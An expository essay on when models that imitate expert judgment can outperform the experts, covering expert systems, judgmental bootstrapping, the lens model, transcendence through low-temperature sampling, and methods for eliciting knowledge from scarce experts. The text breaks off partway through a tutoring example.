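# Using AI models of expert judgment where experts are scarce

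## Expert judgment, imitation and the meaning of "superhuman"

Expert judgment is an answer, rating or decision that a skilled person gives on a case that no formula settles. A lung specialist exercises it when she looks at a page of breathing measurements and writes "emphysema, moderately severe". So does a loan officer who turns down a business whose accounts look fine. An imitative model is one trained to predict what such people would say or do. It may be a regression (a formula fitted to data) with three variables or a large language model. People build these models mostly because experts are scarce, while copying a model costs little. Under some conditions the model's judgments are also more accurate than those of the experts who supplied its training data, though whether this is true depends a good deal on what "more accurate" means.

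Experts are scarce for several reasons, which tend to occur together. Few people can do the work, and they charge high fees and often live far from the patients or farmers who need them. New experts take years to train. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, likened the doctorate and the medical internship to guild apprenticeships, because what the masters know is not in their textbooks. He also held that expertise carries over poorly from one field to another, so a specialist in a neighbouring field is seldom a substitute. Even an available expert may be slow. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a researcher who spent four months studying the records of 25 people to decide which of them were most at risk of suicide, whereas crisis line staff have only minutes to judge a caller's risk.

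### Noise, shared error and ground truth

Noise is scatter in judgments of the same case. A doctor may read the same scan differently on Monday and on Friday, and two doctors may disagree about it. Averaging the answers reduces noise because the high ones offset the low ones. Shared error is a mistake that most experts make in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose that every expert's answer is off by the same amount *b*, and that the answers also scatter independently with variance *s*². The expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is then *b*² + *s*²/*n*, so asking more experts reduces only the second term.

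Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. The psychiatrists treated suspiciousness as a warning sign, and it had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions. Its correlation with the assaults patients later committed was −0.03, effectively zero, so adding another 15 psychiatrists with the same belief would not have improved the predictions.

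That study could expose the mistake because it had a ground truth, the correct answer against which a judgment is scored. Ideally this is an observed outcome, such as whether an assault happened, but very often it is just another opinion. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that many AI benchmarks use human labels as the answer key. If a model started to detect things that people miss, such a benchmark would count those answers as errors, and nobody would notice the improvement.

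### Two earlier ways of copying experts

The first serious attempt to put expert judgment into a computer was to ask the experts how they did it. In a rule-based expert system, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviews a specialist and turns the answers into if-then rules. Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford began this work in 1965, gives the example of PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. It held 55 rules. One of them concludes that emphysema is strongly indicated if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, an equally marked defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume above set thresholds. The engineers drew the rules out of one expert using 100 chosen cases, in less than 50 hours of his time, and then tried the program on 150 new cases. It agreed with the expert's diagnosis in roughly 90 to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on how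 strictly one counted. (That is agreement with the expert. It does not show that either was right.)

Fifty hours is not much, and PUFF was a narrow task. The general difficulty was tacit knowledge, which experts use in judging but cannot state. According to Feigenbaum, an expert keeps much of his knowledge private because he is unable to share it, not because he is unwilling: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Patient questioning about many specific cases could draw out some of this knowledge, but it took time.

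Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, describe how an expert and an engineer refined MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. The expert told the engineer which rules to add. The engineer changed the program and reran old cases, and they discussed whatever had broken. Then the expert tried new cases until something else went wrong, and they began again. Buchanan and Shortliffe came to see the slowness of this loop as one of the key problems in building an expert system. They also found that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could say how certain a new one should be, though they had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others.

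Expert systems could still be useful. XCON, which picked the components for customers' orders at the computer maker DEC, grew to about 2,500 rules and by 1986 had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy. It probably helped that configuring a computer is a task with a parts list and a right answer.

Judgmental bootstrapping skips the interview. The analyst collects an expert's past judgments, along with the facts the expert had in front of them, and fits a statistical model that can then replace the expert. The usual form is a linear regression:

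Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

The X's are the cues, such as a patient's age or test results, and the b's are the weights the expert seems to give them. The only difference from an ordinary forecasting model is that Y′ is the expert's forecast rather than the outcome. The psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the term "bootstrapping" in 1971. The expert does not have to explain anything, so the method can pick up habits the expert is unaware of. Armstrong's example is an interviewer who believes she is judging job skills while the candidate's height, looks and accent sway her. The fitted formula also gives the same answer to the same case every time. Armstrong found eleven comparisons between such formulas and experts working unaided, and the formula forecast more accurately in eight of them.

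A model of expert judgment cannot correct an error that the experts share. In one of the earliest studies, from 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop, and they largely agreed. A model of the typical judge reproduced their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the judges put too much weight on the length of the ear. The model did at least reveal this mistake, which the judges' agreement had hidden.

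### How a language model imitates

Regression of this kind can handle about five cues at most, and someone has to express each one as a number. A language model has neither limit because it takes in ordinary text. In the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next small piece of text in documents that people wrote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as fitting the model's probabilities to the distribution of human responses. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such a model imitates a group of people, with their various abilities and biases, rather than any one person.

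Suppose that 60% of the doctors whose notes are in the training data would give a certain patient drug X, 25% would give drug Y and 15% would give drug Z. A model that has learned this perfectly will assign those probabilities to the three drugs. A setting called the sampling temperature determines how the model chooses an answer from them. At a temperature of 1, it picks X 60% of the time, which reproduces the doctors' disagreement, including the noise. Near 0, it almost always picks X. Zhang and colleagues proved that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which is one reason a model that imitates experts can outperform them. But if the 60% are wrong because of something they all learned in medical school, a model at low temperature will be wrong almost every time.

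Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand answers by cardiologists. This is still imitation, as Cunningham notes, but of a narrower group. If paid generalists write the examples, the model may lose some of what it had learned from specialists.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can teach a model to give answers that no person has given before. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a human rating, a rubric (a list of scoring criteria written by experts) or an outcome such as a won game.

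### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Superhuman imitation means that an imitative model gives more accurate answers than the experts it learned from. Cunningham sets out four ways to compare a single model with a group of people. Here *a* is the true answer to a question, *x*ᵢ is the answer of expert *i*, *x̄* is the average of all the experts' answers, and E is the average over questions. The model's error is the squared distance between its answer and *a*, averaged over questions.

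A small example shows how much the four can differ. The true answer to each of two questions is 100. Expert A answers 100 and 80, Expert B answers 80 and 100, and the model's answers are both 95. The model is off by 5 each time, so its mean squared error is 25.

| Standard | The model must do at least as well as | Error it must not exceed | Value in the example | Does the model (25) pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
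| Weak | the average expert | mean over *i* of E[(*a* − *x*ᵢ)²] | 200 | yes |
| Medium | the experts' averaged answer | E[(*a* − *x̄*)²] | 100 | yes |
| Strong | the best expert | minimum over *i* of E[(*a* − *x*ᵢ)²] | 200 | yes |
| Super-strong | the best expert on each question | E[minimum over *i* of (*a* − *x*ᵢ)²] | 0 | no |

Each expert is exactly right once and off by 20 once, so each has a mean squared error of (0 + 400)/2 = 200. Their averaged answers are 90 and 90, which have a mean squared error of 100. On each question one of the two experts is exactly right, so the last standard allows no error.

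A model trained on A and B would get 90 by simply averaging them. To reach 95, it has to put three quarters of the weight on whichever expert knows the question, which it can learn to do if people mostly write about what they know. If it put all the weight on that expert, it would answer 100 both times and match the fourth standard as well.

The standards in the table are not in order of difficulty. In the example, the averaged answer is harder to beat than the best expert. But if A had answered 100 both times and B 80 both times, the best expert would be harder to beat, with an error of 0, while the averaged answer would still have an error of 100. Cunningham therefore says that the medium and strong standards can't be ranked. He treats the super-strong standard as the most demanding and says it takes more than removing noise and combining specialisms. That is usually right, but if the experts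 answer 90 and 110, their average is correct while each expert is off by 10, so simple averaging meets the super-strong standard.

The fourth test compares the model with the best expert for each question, chosen after the answers are in. A hospital can send heart cases to a cardiologist, but it cannot know in advance which of two cardiologists will be right about a particular patient. So a model that fails the super-strong standard may still beat anything the hospital could arrange with the same people. Where no specialist is within reach, even the weak standard is higher than the level of expertise the patient would otherwise get.

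Other writers use different terms, and some use "superhuman" to mean something else. The technical term "transcendence" corresponds to the strong standard. Zhang and colleagues define it as a model earning a strictly higher average score, on whatever score one chooses, than the best of the experts behind its data. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, a study of imitating physical control, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call behaviour superhuman if it is at least as good as a human demonstration on every performance measure at once. In a task of pointing with a computer cursor, their method reached that level against 78% of the human demonstrations, compared with 50% for a standard method. This would be a severe test for an adviser, since a model that was more accurate than a doctor but slower would fail it.

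### Imitation as one part of training

All four standards test whether a model beats the experts, but not how it learned to. Current language models learn partly by imitation and partly by other means. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the usual sequence as large-scale text prediction, followed by supervised learning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is typical. Its training data included more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, and learning to predict them is a form of imitation. But OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits the model to years of work on reinforcement learning. It reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. The score doesn't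 show how much of this ability comes from imitating mathematicians. Some may come from reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics because a program can check many of the answers.

The successes and failures of such models are therefore only partly evidence about imitation. Smaller systems provide cleaner evidence. Bootstrapping regressions learn only from experts' judgments. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model purely to predict the text of human games, and set aside any later tuning. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, on paragraphs from artificial experts, each a list of true and false facts about invented people and places. But this evidence is further from real work, such as treating a sick child in a rural clinic. A trial of a chatbot in that clinic tests what a health service might actually use, but it cannot show how much of the result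 came from copying doctors.

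## Judging whether a model of experts can beat the experts

Copying experts improves accuracy on some tasks and not on others, and anyone about to pay for a model would like to know beforehand which kind they have. For a regression fitted to one expert, psychologists have had an equation for this since 1964. It builds on the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured a judge looking at something she cannot see directly, such as a disease, through a set of cues that she can see, such as test results. An analyst can fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the judge. The lens model equation relates the two:

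rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₛ²)·√(1 − Rₑ²)

All five quantities are correlations:

- **rₐ**, achievement, is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Rₑ**, predictability, is how closely the best linear formula follows the outcomes.
- **Rₛ**, consistency, is how closely the formula fitted to the expert follows her judgments.
- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as she should.
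- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to be right when she departs from her own formula, because she has noticed something outside the cues or combines them in a way that a weighted sum can't express.

A formula never departs from itself. If it replaces the expert, Rₛ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and what remains is G·Rₑ.

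Take an expert with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.7. A model of her scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0, she scores 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.44 and the model is far ahead. If C is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.20, which brings her to 0.65, and she beats her model by a little. In general the expert wins if

C > [G·Rₑ / √(1 − Rₑ²)] × √[(1 − Rₛ) / (1 + Rₛ)]

In the example, that means a C above 0.37. If her consistency were 0.9 instead of 0.7, a C of just over 0.20 would be enough, because the model would have less inconsistency to remove.

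The psychologist Paul Meehl called one kind of knowledge outside the model a "broken leg" cue. A formula that picks racehorses from their past form may still pick a horse with a broken leg, even though anybody at the track can see that it won't win. Armstrong expected models of experts to do poorly on such cases, but he knew of no researcher who had found the problem to be serious.

A low Rₛ can mean that an expert's judgments are noisy, or that they follow a good nonlinear rule, in which case C will probably be positive. For example, a doctor who worries about both very high and very low blood pressure may apply exactly the same rule every day, but a straight-line formula will fit her judgments badly, so her Rₛ will be low.

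### What happened when researchers tried it

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a model should predict better than the person behind it, and then checked whether real clinical decisions meet those conditions. The data came from 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality test. There were 861 patients. As Armstrong describes it, Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician on 123 cases and tested it on the other 738, and for 79% of the clinicians the formula was more accurate. With 86 cases to learn from, the figure was 72%. Going up to 215 brought no further gain. (A count of winners doesn't show by how much they won, and Armstrong rated this gain as modest.)

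The formula won eight of the eleven comparisons Armstrong collected, tied two and lost one. In the most lopsided win, 98 psychology graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 new students. Each graduate student predicted less accurately than their own formula, and most of the formulas also beat the best graduate student and the graduate students' combined forecast.

The formulas did worse than the experts only on data from the Israeli military, where 116 interviewers had rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts. The interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, and the formulas' ratings correlated 0.216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, which one wouldn't expect to keep a soldier out of trouble, and the formulas did so every time.

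One of the eight wins was originally reported as a loss. In an early study of bankers predicting bankruptcies, the models beat the bankers only 23% of the time. After Goldberg transformed some badly skewed financial variables and refitted the models, the figure rose to 72%. So a model may do poorly because it is poorly specified. In five of the eleven comparisons, researchers tested the formula on the same cases they had used to build it. This is bad practice, but it probably does less harm here than usual because they fitted the formulas to the experts' judgments, not the outcomes.

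Two meta-analyses cover many more tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The average judge had an achievement of 0.55. The average model of a judge had a validity of 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across tasks. They calculated the 0.64 from the equation as G·Rₑ, and point out that only a trial on new cases can establish a model's accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which the judges got feedback during the task. The average gain across their 52 tasks was 0.07.

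Most of the people in these studies were students. Whether real experts gain as much is the more useful question, and the answers are all over the place:

| Average gain in correlation from using the model | All judges | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, 259 tasks | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Kaufmann and Wittmann, 52 tasks | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Kaufmann and Wittmann, subset of 44 tasks | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
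| The same 44 tasks, corrected for measurement error and similar faults | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The equation helps explain the top row. Karelaia and Hogarth's experts had an average C of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. Based on the experts' averages, the equation gives about 0.42 for their use of the cues alone, compared with 0.50 for their models. The experts' knowledge outside the model added roughly 0.06, which closed most of the gap.

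But only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts, and Kaufmann and Wittmann's smaller set of tasks shows the opposite pattern. They emphasize the corrected figures, but the uncorrected figures for the same tasks also show the reversal, so the choice of tasks and the method of averaging seem to matter more than the correction. Only one study in their collection gave experts and novices the same problems. It had two of each, forecasting temperature and rain, and the model gained nothing on any of the four tasks. Nobody seems to know how much experts gain on average.

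The results also varied widely around the average. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the model as ahead in 42 of 52 tasks, but their list of individual results shows 35 gains, six differences of 0.00 and eleven losses. The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. The largest gain, 0.73, came when eight students guessed other students' attitudes from interviews.

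Results in medicine are mixed. A model scored 0.07 higher than nine physicians who assessed the probability of coronary artery disease. It scored 0.05 lower than general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and 0.01 lower than three pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from real biopsy slides.

The pathologists' case may be relevant to the others because the pathologists had to find the signs on the slide themselves, whereas most studies give the judge a sheet of ready-made numbers. Much of a specialist's skill lies in finding those signs, and a regression on a list of findings uses only what someone has already found. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models gained more when the researcher supplied the cues (0.10) than when the judge had to find them (0.05). They also found that models did better, relative to the judge, where outcomes were more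 predictable and where the judge was less consistent.

### The equal-weights objection

In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reanalyzed four of the data sets behind these claims, including Goldberg's clinicians and the student grades. They put every cue on the same scale, set its sign so that higher values predicted higher outcomes, and added the cues up. According to Armstrong, these sums predicted better than the models of the judges.

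Suppose the outcome depends on two unrelated cues, one of which matters twice as much as the other. A sum that weights them equally still has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal formula. The correlation is higher if the cues tend to rise and fall together, as they often do. But if the sum subtracts the lesser of two unrelated cues when it should add it, the correlation drops to 0.32.

So the experts in these studies contributed the list of cues and the knowledge of whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Their weights, which bootstrapping is meant to recover, added little or nothing. In one of Armstrong's eleven comparisons, six people learned to judge the "worth" of ellipses of different sizes, shapes and colours. The formulas fitted to their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the people themselves. But when the researchers asked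 them what weight they put on size, shape and colour, formulas built from the answers also scored 0.89, so the regression had found no tacit knowledge. Similarly, in New Zealand, a model of how 38 judges sentenced sex offenders was about as accurate as an equal weighting of the features the judges used.

Dawes continued the argument in his 1979 article *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry.

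An equally weighted sum of the cues is worth building first, since it takes only an afternoon. If an expensive imitative model can't beat it, the experts' finer judgments weren't adding anything the model could pick up. But the comparison requires cues that someone can write down as numbers, and it must be known whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. People want language models for work like reading case histories, where it is hard to see what an equally weighted sum would be.

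### Many experts

A model of one person can remove that person's inconsistency but can't add anything she doesn't know. A model of many people can. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it may come out ahead of all of them:

- **Denoising.** The experts answer the same kinds of question and make different mistakes, which cancel out.
- **Selection.** The experts know about different things, and the model gives each question the answer of those who know about it.
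- **Generalisation.** No expert knows the answer, but it follows from things that several of them know separately.

Cunningham had earlier described much the same three, calling them noise, specialisation and interpolation, and he added two more. One is priors, meaning the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, but using that knowledge might depend on how the prompt is worded. A question about where Venus will be on 16 June prompts the model for the answer an astronomer would give, whereas an unfinished log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", prompts it for a prediction of the observation itself. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people because of its priors.

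His fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge. Experts can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced, so someone with a model of their judgment can search for answers that the model rates highly.

### Why a low temperature works like a vote

Zhang and colleagues give the formal definition of transcendence. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward of f over the test questions and over the answers f gives to them. A trained model f̂ achieves transcendence if

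R(f̂) > max over i of R(fᵢ)

Now suppose that each of *k* experts is equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that imitates them perfectly gives answer y with probability

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

The model's score is then the plain average of the experts' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so under this assumption a model that imitates the experts perfectly never beats the best of them.

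Lowering the sampling temperature changes the result. In its usual form, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the doctors choosing between drugs X, Y and Z, a temperature of 0.5 turns shares of 60%, 25% and 15% into 81%, 14% and 5%. As τ approaches 0, the most popular answer takes everything. If each expert has one answer per question, f̄(y | x) is simply the share of experts who favour y, and picking the largest share is counting votes. (Strictly it's a plurality, because the winner doesn't need more than half.)

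Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at some low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when this vote does. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge. The method works even with a single expert who gives the right answer most of the time and otherwise picks at random, because her most frequent answer is the right one. Similarly, a regression can smooth out one judge's inconsistency.

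They tested the idea on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained three fairly small models to predict the text of the games one character at a time, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

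At a temperature near 0, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a noisy player of 1500, who mostly finds reasonable moves but sometimes blunders, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy player of 2000, because he doesn't understand some things. Consistent with this, they found that the moves in a given position varied less as the cap went up. This evidence is only suggestive, because they could measure the variation only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames.

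Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions in each game. For the model capped at 1000, going from temperature 1 to nearly 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on an average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. It improved by avoiding blunders rather than by finding new ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert couldn't.

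They also tried lower temperatures with several ordinary language models on a reading-comprehension test, and scores rose there too. That supports using low temperatures but doesn't show that those models beat the people who wrote their training text.

Abreu and colleagues repeated the denoising test with facts in place of chess moves. The facts formed a large network linking invented people and places. They trained a model on the writings of 100 artificial experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

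Although each expert was wrong four times out of five, their combined vote could still be right because each was wrong in a different, random way. The wrong votes were spread over a great many names, so the right name received the most votes. Real experts' mistakes are rarely this random and varied.

### Experts have to write about what they know

The proof that perfect imitation can't outperform every expert assumed that all experts were equally likely to answer every question. In practice, cardiologists write most of what is written about hearts, so a model trained on people's writing learns to answer heart questions mostly as cardiologists would. This can let it outperform every expert without lowering the temperature.

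Suppose Expert A is right about hearts 90% of the time and about lungs 50% of the time, and Expert B is the other way round. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their stronger subject, a model that imitates the text will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. If both write equally about everything, it will be right 70% of the time, no better than either expert. If each writes only 20% of the text on their stronger subject, it will be right 58% of the time.

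Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts a and b:

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here rₓ(a) is the expected reward of expert a on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. The condition is that, on the whole, the expert who is better on a question also writes more about it. Imitation alone can't beat both experts unless this holds.

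Their experiment divided the network of facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different set of strengths. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to their own areas. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

Some subjects fail the condition. Cunningham mentions conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. His usual example is astrology. A model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about Virgos like an astrologer. The same problem could arise with a medical topic on which enthusiasts post daily and specialists publish one careful paper a year. Cunningham also uses a small linear model to show that if everybody wrote about everything, the computer might learn an average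 of people's beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew best.

### Answers that no expert has

Generalisation sounds the most impressive of the three and has the weakest evidence. Cunningham's argument for it is algebraically sound, as a farming example shows. Farmer A has always fertilised her fields, and has harvested 15 tonnes with irrigation and 9 without, so irrigation adds 6. Farmer B has always irrigated, and has harvested 15 tonnes with fertiliser and 11 without, so fertiliser adds 4. Neither has seen a field with neither treatment, but a model trained on both farmers' accounts can estimate its yield as 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 tonnes. This is right if the two effects add up. If fertiliser does nothing for a dry field, the yield is 9 tonnes, and neither farmer has the experience to correct the estimate.

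Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model does this. They used questions that require two facts in sequence, such as who founded a company and where that person was born, chosen so that no single expert knew both. This time the experts wrote nothing false, and the billion-parameter model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge.

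The model scored 34% on the questions that crossed between experts, while guessing from which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped much more, taking it past 60%. As Abreu and colleagues note, writing down the middle fact turns the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer, so it becomes a case of selection. This suggests that anyone whose cases fall between specialisms could ask the model to state what each specialist would contribute before it answers.

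### The corn judges

All of this depends on the experts' judgment having some validity. A model of the 1917 corn judges could improve on them very little, although their close agreement and easily copied ratings made them look like excellent candidates for modeling. In terms of the lens model equation, their high consistency left little noise to remove, and the remaining term, G·Rₑ, was small because the judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

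Armstrong notes that Hughes, who ran the study, never reported how well the judges predicted the crop, so the study can't show whether the model predicted better or worse than they did. Their accuracy was probably similar, because the model followed the judges' ratings so closely.

Better weights might not have helped them either. In *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, Love and Wentz (1917) compared the appearance of seed ears with the yield they produced. Length, weight, number of kernel rows and several other features correlated too weakly with yield to be useful in judging seed corn. Only the circumference of the ear had a significant relation to yield. They concluded that neither a judge at a corn show nor a farmer could pick out high-yielding ears by appearance. So Rₑ was low as well as G, and no formula that used those cues could have predicted much.

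When experts share a bad rule, their inconsistency may even do some good. Armstrong gives the example of peer review at academic journals. Experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, and he remarks that researchers with such findings should hope reviewing stays unreliable, because that gives them a chance of being published. A model of the reviewers would remove that chance by applying their bias consistently.

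### A short test of suitability

Four checks are worth making before collecting a training set. They need only a few experts and a modest number of past cases.

**Are the experts noisy?** You can test this by giving them some of the same cases twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their answers. Armstrong thinks a week is usually enough. In the bankruptcy study, the researcher included 10 of the 60 companies twice, and the bankers gave the same verdict in 89% of cases, which leaves some room for improvement but not a lot. If experts repeat themselves exactly and also agree with each other, a model is unlikely to be more accurate than they are. It may still be worth building, because a model that is only as good as a scarce expert can be used in many places at once.

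**Do the experts' judgments have some validity?** Checking this requires cases with known outcomes, and agreement among the experts is no substitute. Armstrong describes three job interviewers, with between 6 and 26 years of experience, whose ratings had a correlation of about 0.06 with the later performance of the people they hired. Models of the interviewers did much better than two of them and tied with the third. But a model's correlation can be much higher than 0.06 and still be too low to be of much use for hiring.

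**Do their errors differ?** One way to check is to look at the cases the experts got wrong and see whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated on one option. Abreu and colleagues' artificial experts were wrong 80% of the time, and their answers still made good training data. But a vote can't correct experts who are wrong only 30% of the time if they all give the same wrong answer each time. With specialists, it also helps to check who wrote the material on each subject.

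Zhang and colleagues assume in their proofs that new cases will resemble the old ones. This assumption is safest for single judgments, such as reading a scan. It is riskier for long sequences of actions because, as Cunningham points out, a small early departure from what an expert would do can put the model in a situation that no expert ever recorded, where it is likely to make further errors. Even single judgments will occasionally involve a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account. Armstrong suggests using the model as long as nothing important has changed, and otherwise having the analyst overrule it or build a new one.

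## Collecting judgments from scarce experts

Experts leave out much of the answer when asked how they make their judgments. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The teachers explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

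These experts were trying to teach, so they had no reason to hold anything back. But as a skill becomes automatic with practice, people stop noticing parts of it. The experts omitted decisions at the highest rate, and decisions are what a model most needs to imitate them. The 73% figure is rough because the list included only five decisions.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what an expert notices and decides while working. The three experts also did an interview of this kind. They described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, which still left out about a third. The true gap is probably larger, because the list omits any step that no surgeon could put into words.

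### Decisions and records

The alternative is to give experts cases and record their decisions, as in judgmental bootstrapping. This captures habits that experts can't describe and takes about as long as the decisions themselves, but it doesn't reveal their reasons.

The cases can be real or constructed. Real cases contain the mixture of facts that experts meet in practice, and some have known outcomes. But the facts in real cases tend to vary together, which makes it hard to tell which ones the expert is responding to. In constructed cases, the analyst can vary one fact at a time. Armstrong gives the example of a brand whose price rises sharply while competitors' prices fall, stay the same or rise. Some of these combinations may never have occurred. He adds that the cases must still seem realistic to the experts.

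Records of past work, such as old case notes or replies to customers, take almost no expert time to collect, and there may be thousands of them. But people wrote them in a hurry and for other purposes. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Chinese online medical consultations, replies that physicians wrote with time to deliberate scored higher than both the replies on record and the strongest language model. A model that copied the records perfectly would therefore give worse answers than physicians who had time to deliberate.

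### Getting experts to talk

In a think-aloud session, the expert says what she is thinking as she works on a case, and an analyst later studies the transcript. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide for builders of knowledge-based systems, also allows the expert to comment afterwards on a recording, or a second expert to watch and comment. Shadbolt suggests one or two practice sessions on a simple task, because people have to learn to think aloud. Sessions are slow and cover only a few cases, so the cases should be representative. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared thinking aloud with a structured interview and two exercises in which experts sort or arrange the concepts of their field. Thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four methods in their study, which used eight experts in each of two fields.

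A structured interview works best when it stays close to particular cases. Shadbolt's list of questions covers the last case the expert saw, an unusual case, why she would take a particular step, when she wouldn't, and what she would do if some fact were different. In one of his transcripts, a geologist begins by looking at the grain size of a rock. When asked why, he explains this habit with a rule that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground.

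Interviews are good for collecting reasons and exceptions, but poor for anything the expert does by eye. A worse problem, which Shadbolt calls a common experience, is that an expert makes a perfectly valid decision and then gives a spurious justification for it. A model trained on the justifications would learn the wrong thing, so it is worth checking stated rules against the same expert's decisions on new cases.

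Experts can also compare answers, for instance by picking the best and worst of five. This is usually quicker than writing an answer, and it captures some of their tacit knowledge. But it doesn't record the experts' reasons, and if all five answers are bad, it doesn't produce a good one.

### How teachers respond to a mistake

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined several of these methods in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* to find out what good teachers do when a child gets a maths problem wrong. They used transcripts from an American online tutoring service for primary-school children, where the tutors are mostly novices and teach by text chat. They searched the transcripts for phrases tutors use to flag a mistake, such as "good try" and "not quite".

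For the first few weeks, a researcher gave two experienced teachers about 20 of these exchanges at a time. The teachers rewrote the tutor's replies to make them more useful and caring, then met the researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they had wanted to react, and why. After four meetings, a pattern had emerged. Before replying, the teachers guessed at what the child did or didn't understand, then chose a way of helping and had a purpose for it.

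Wang and colleagues turned this into three decisions, each with a menu of options:

- **The error.** The child may have guessed, misread the question, slipped up in the arithmetic, had the right idea without being able to carry it through, or answered imprecisely.
- **The strategy.** The teacher might ask a question, give a hint, simplify the problem or work through an example, among other things.
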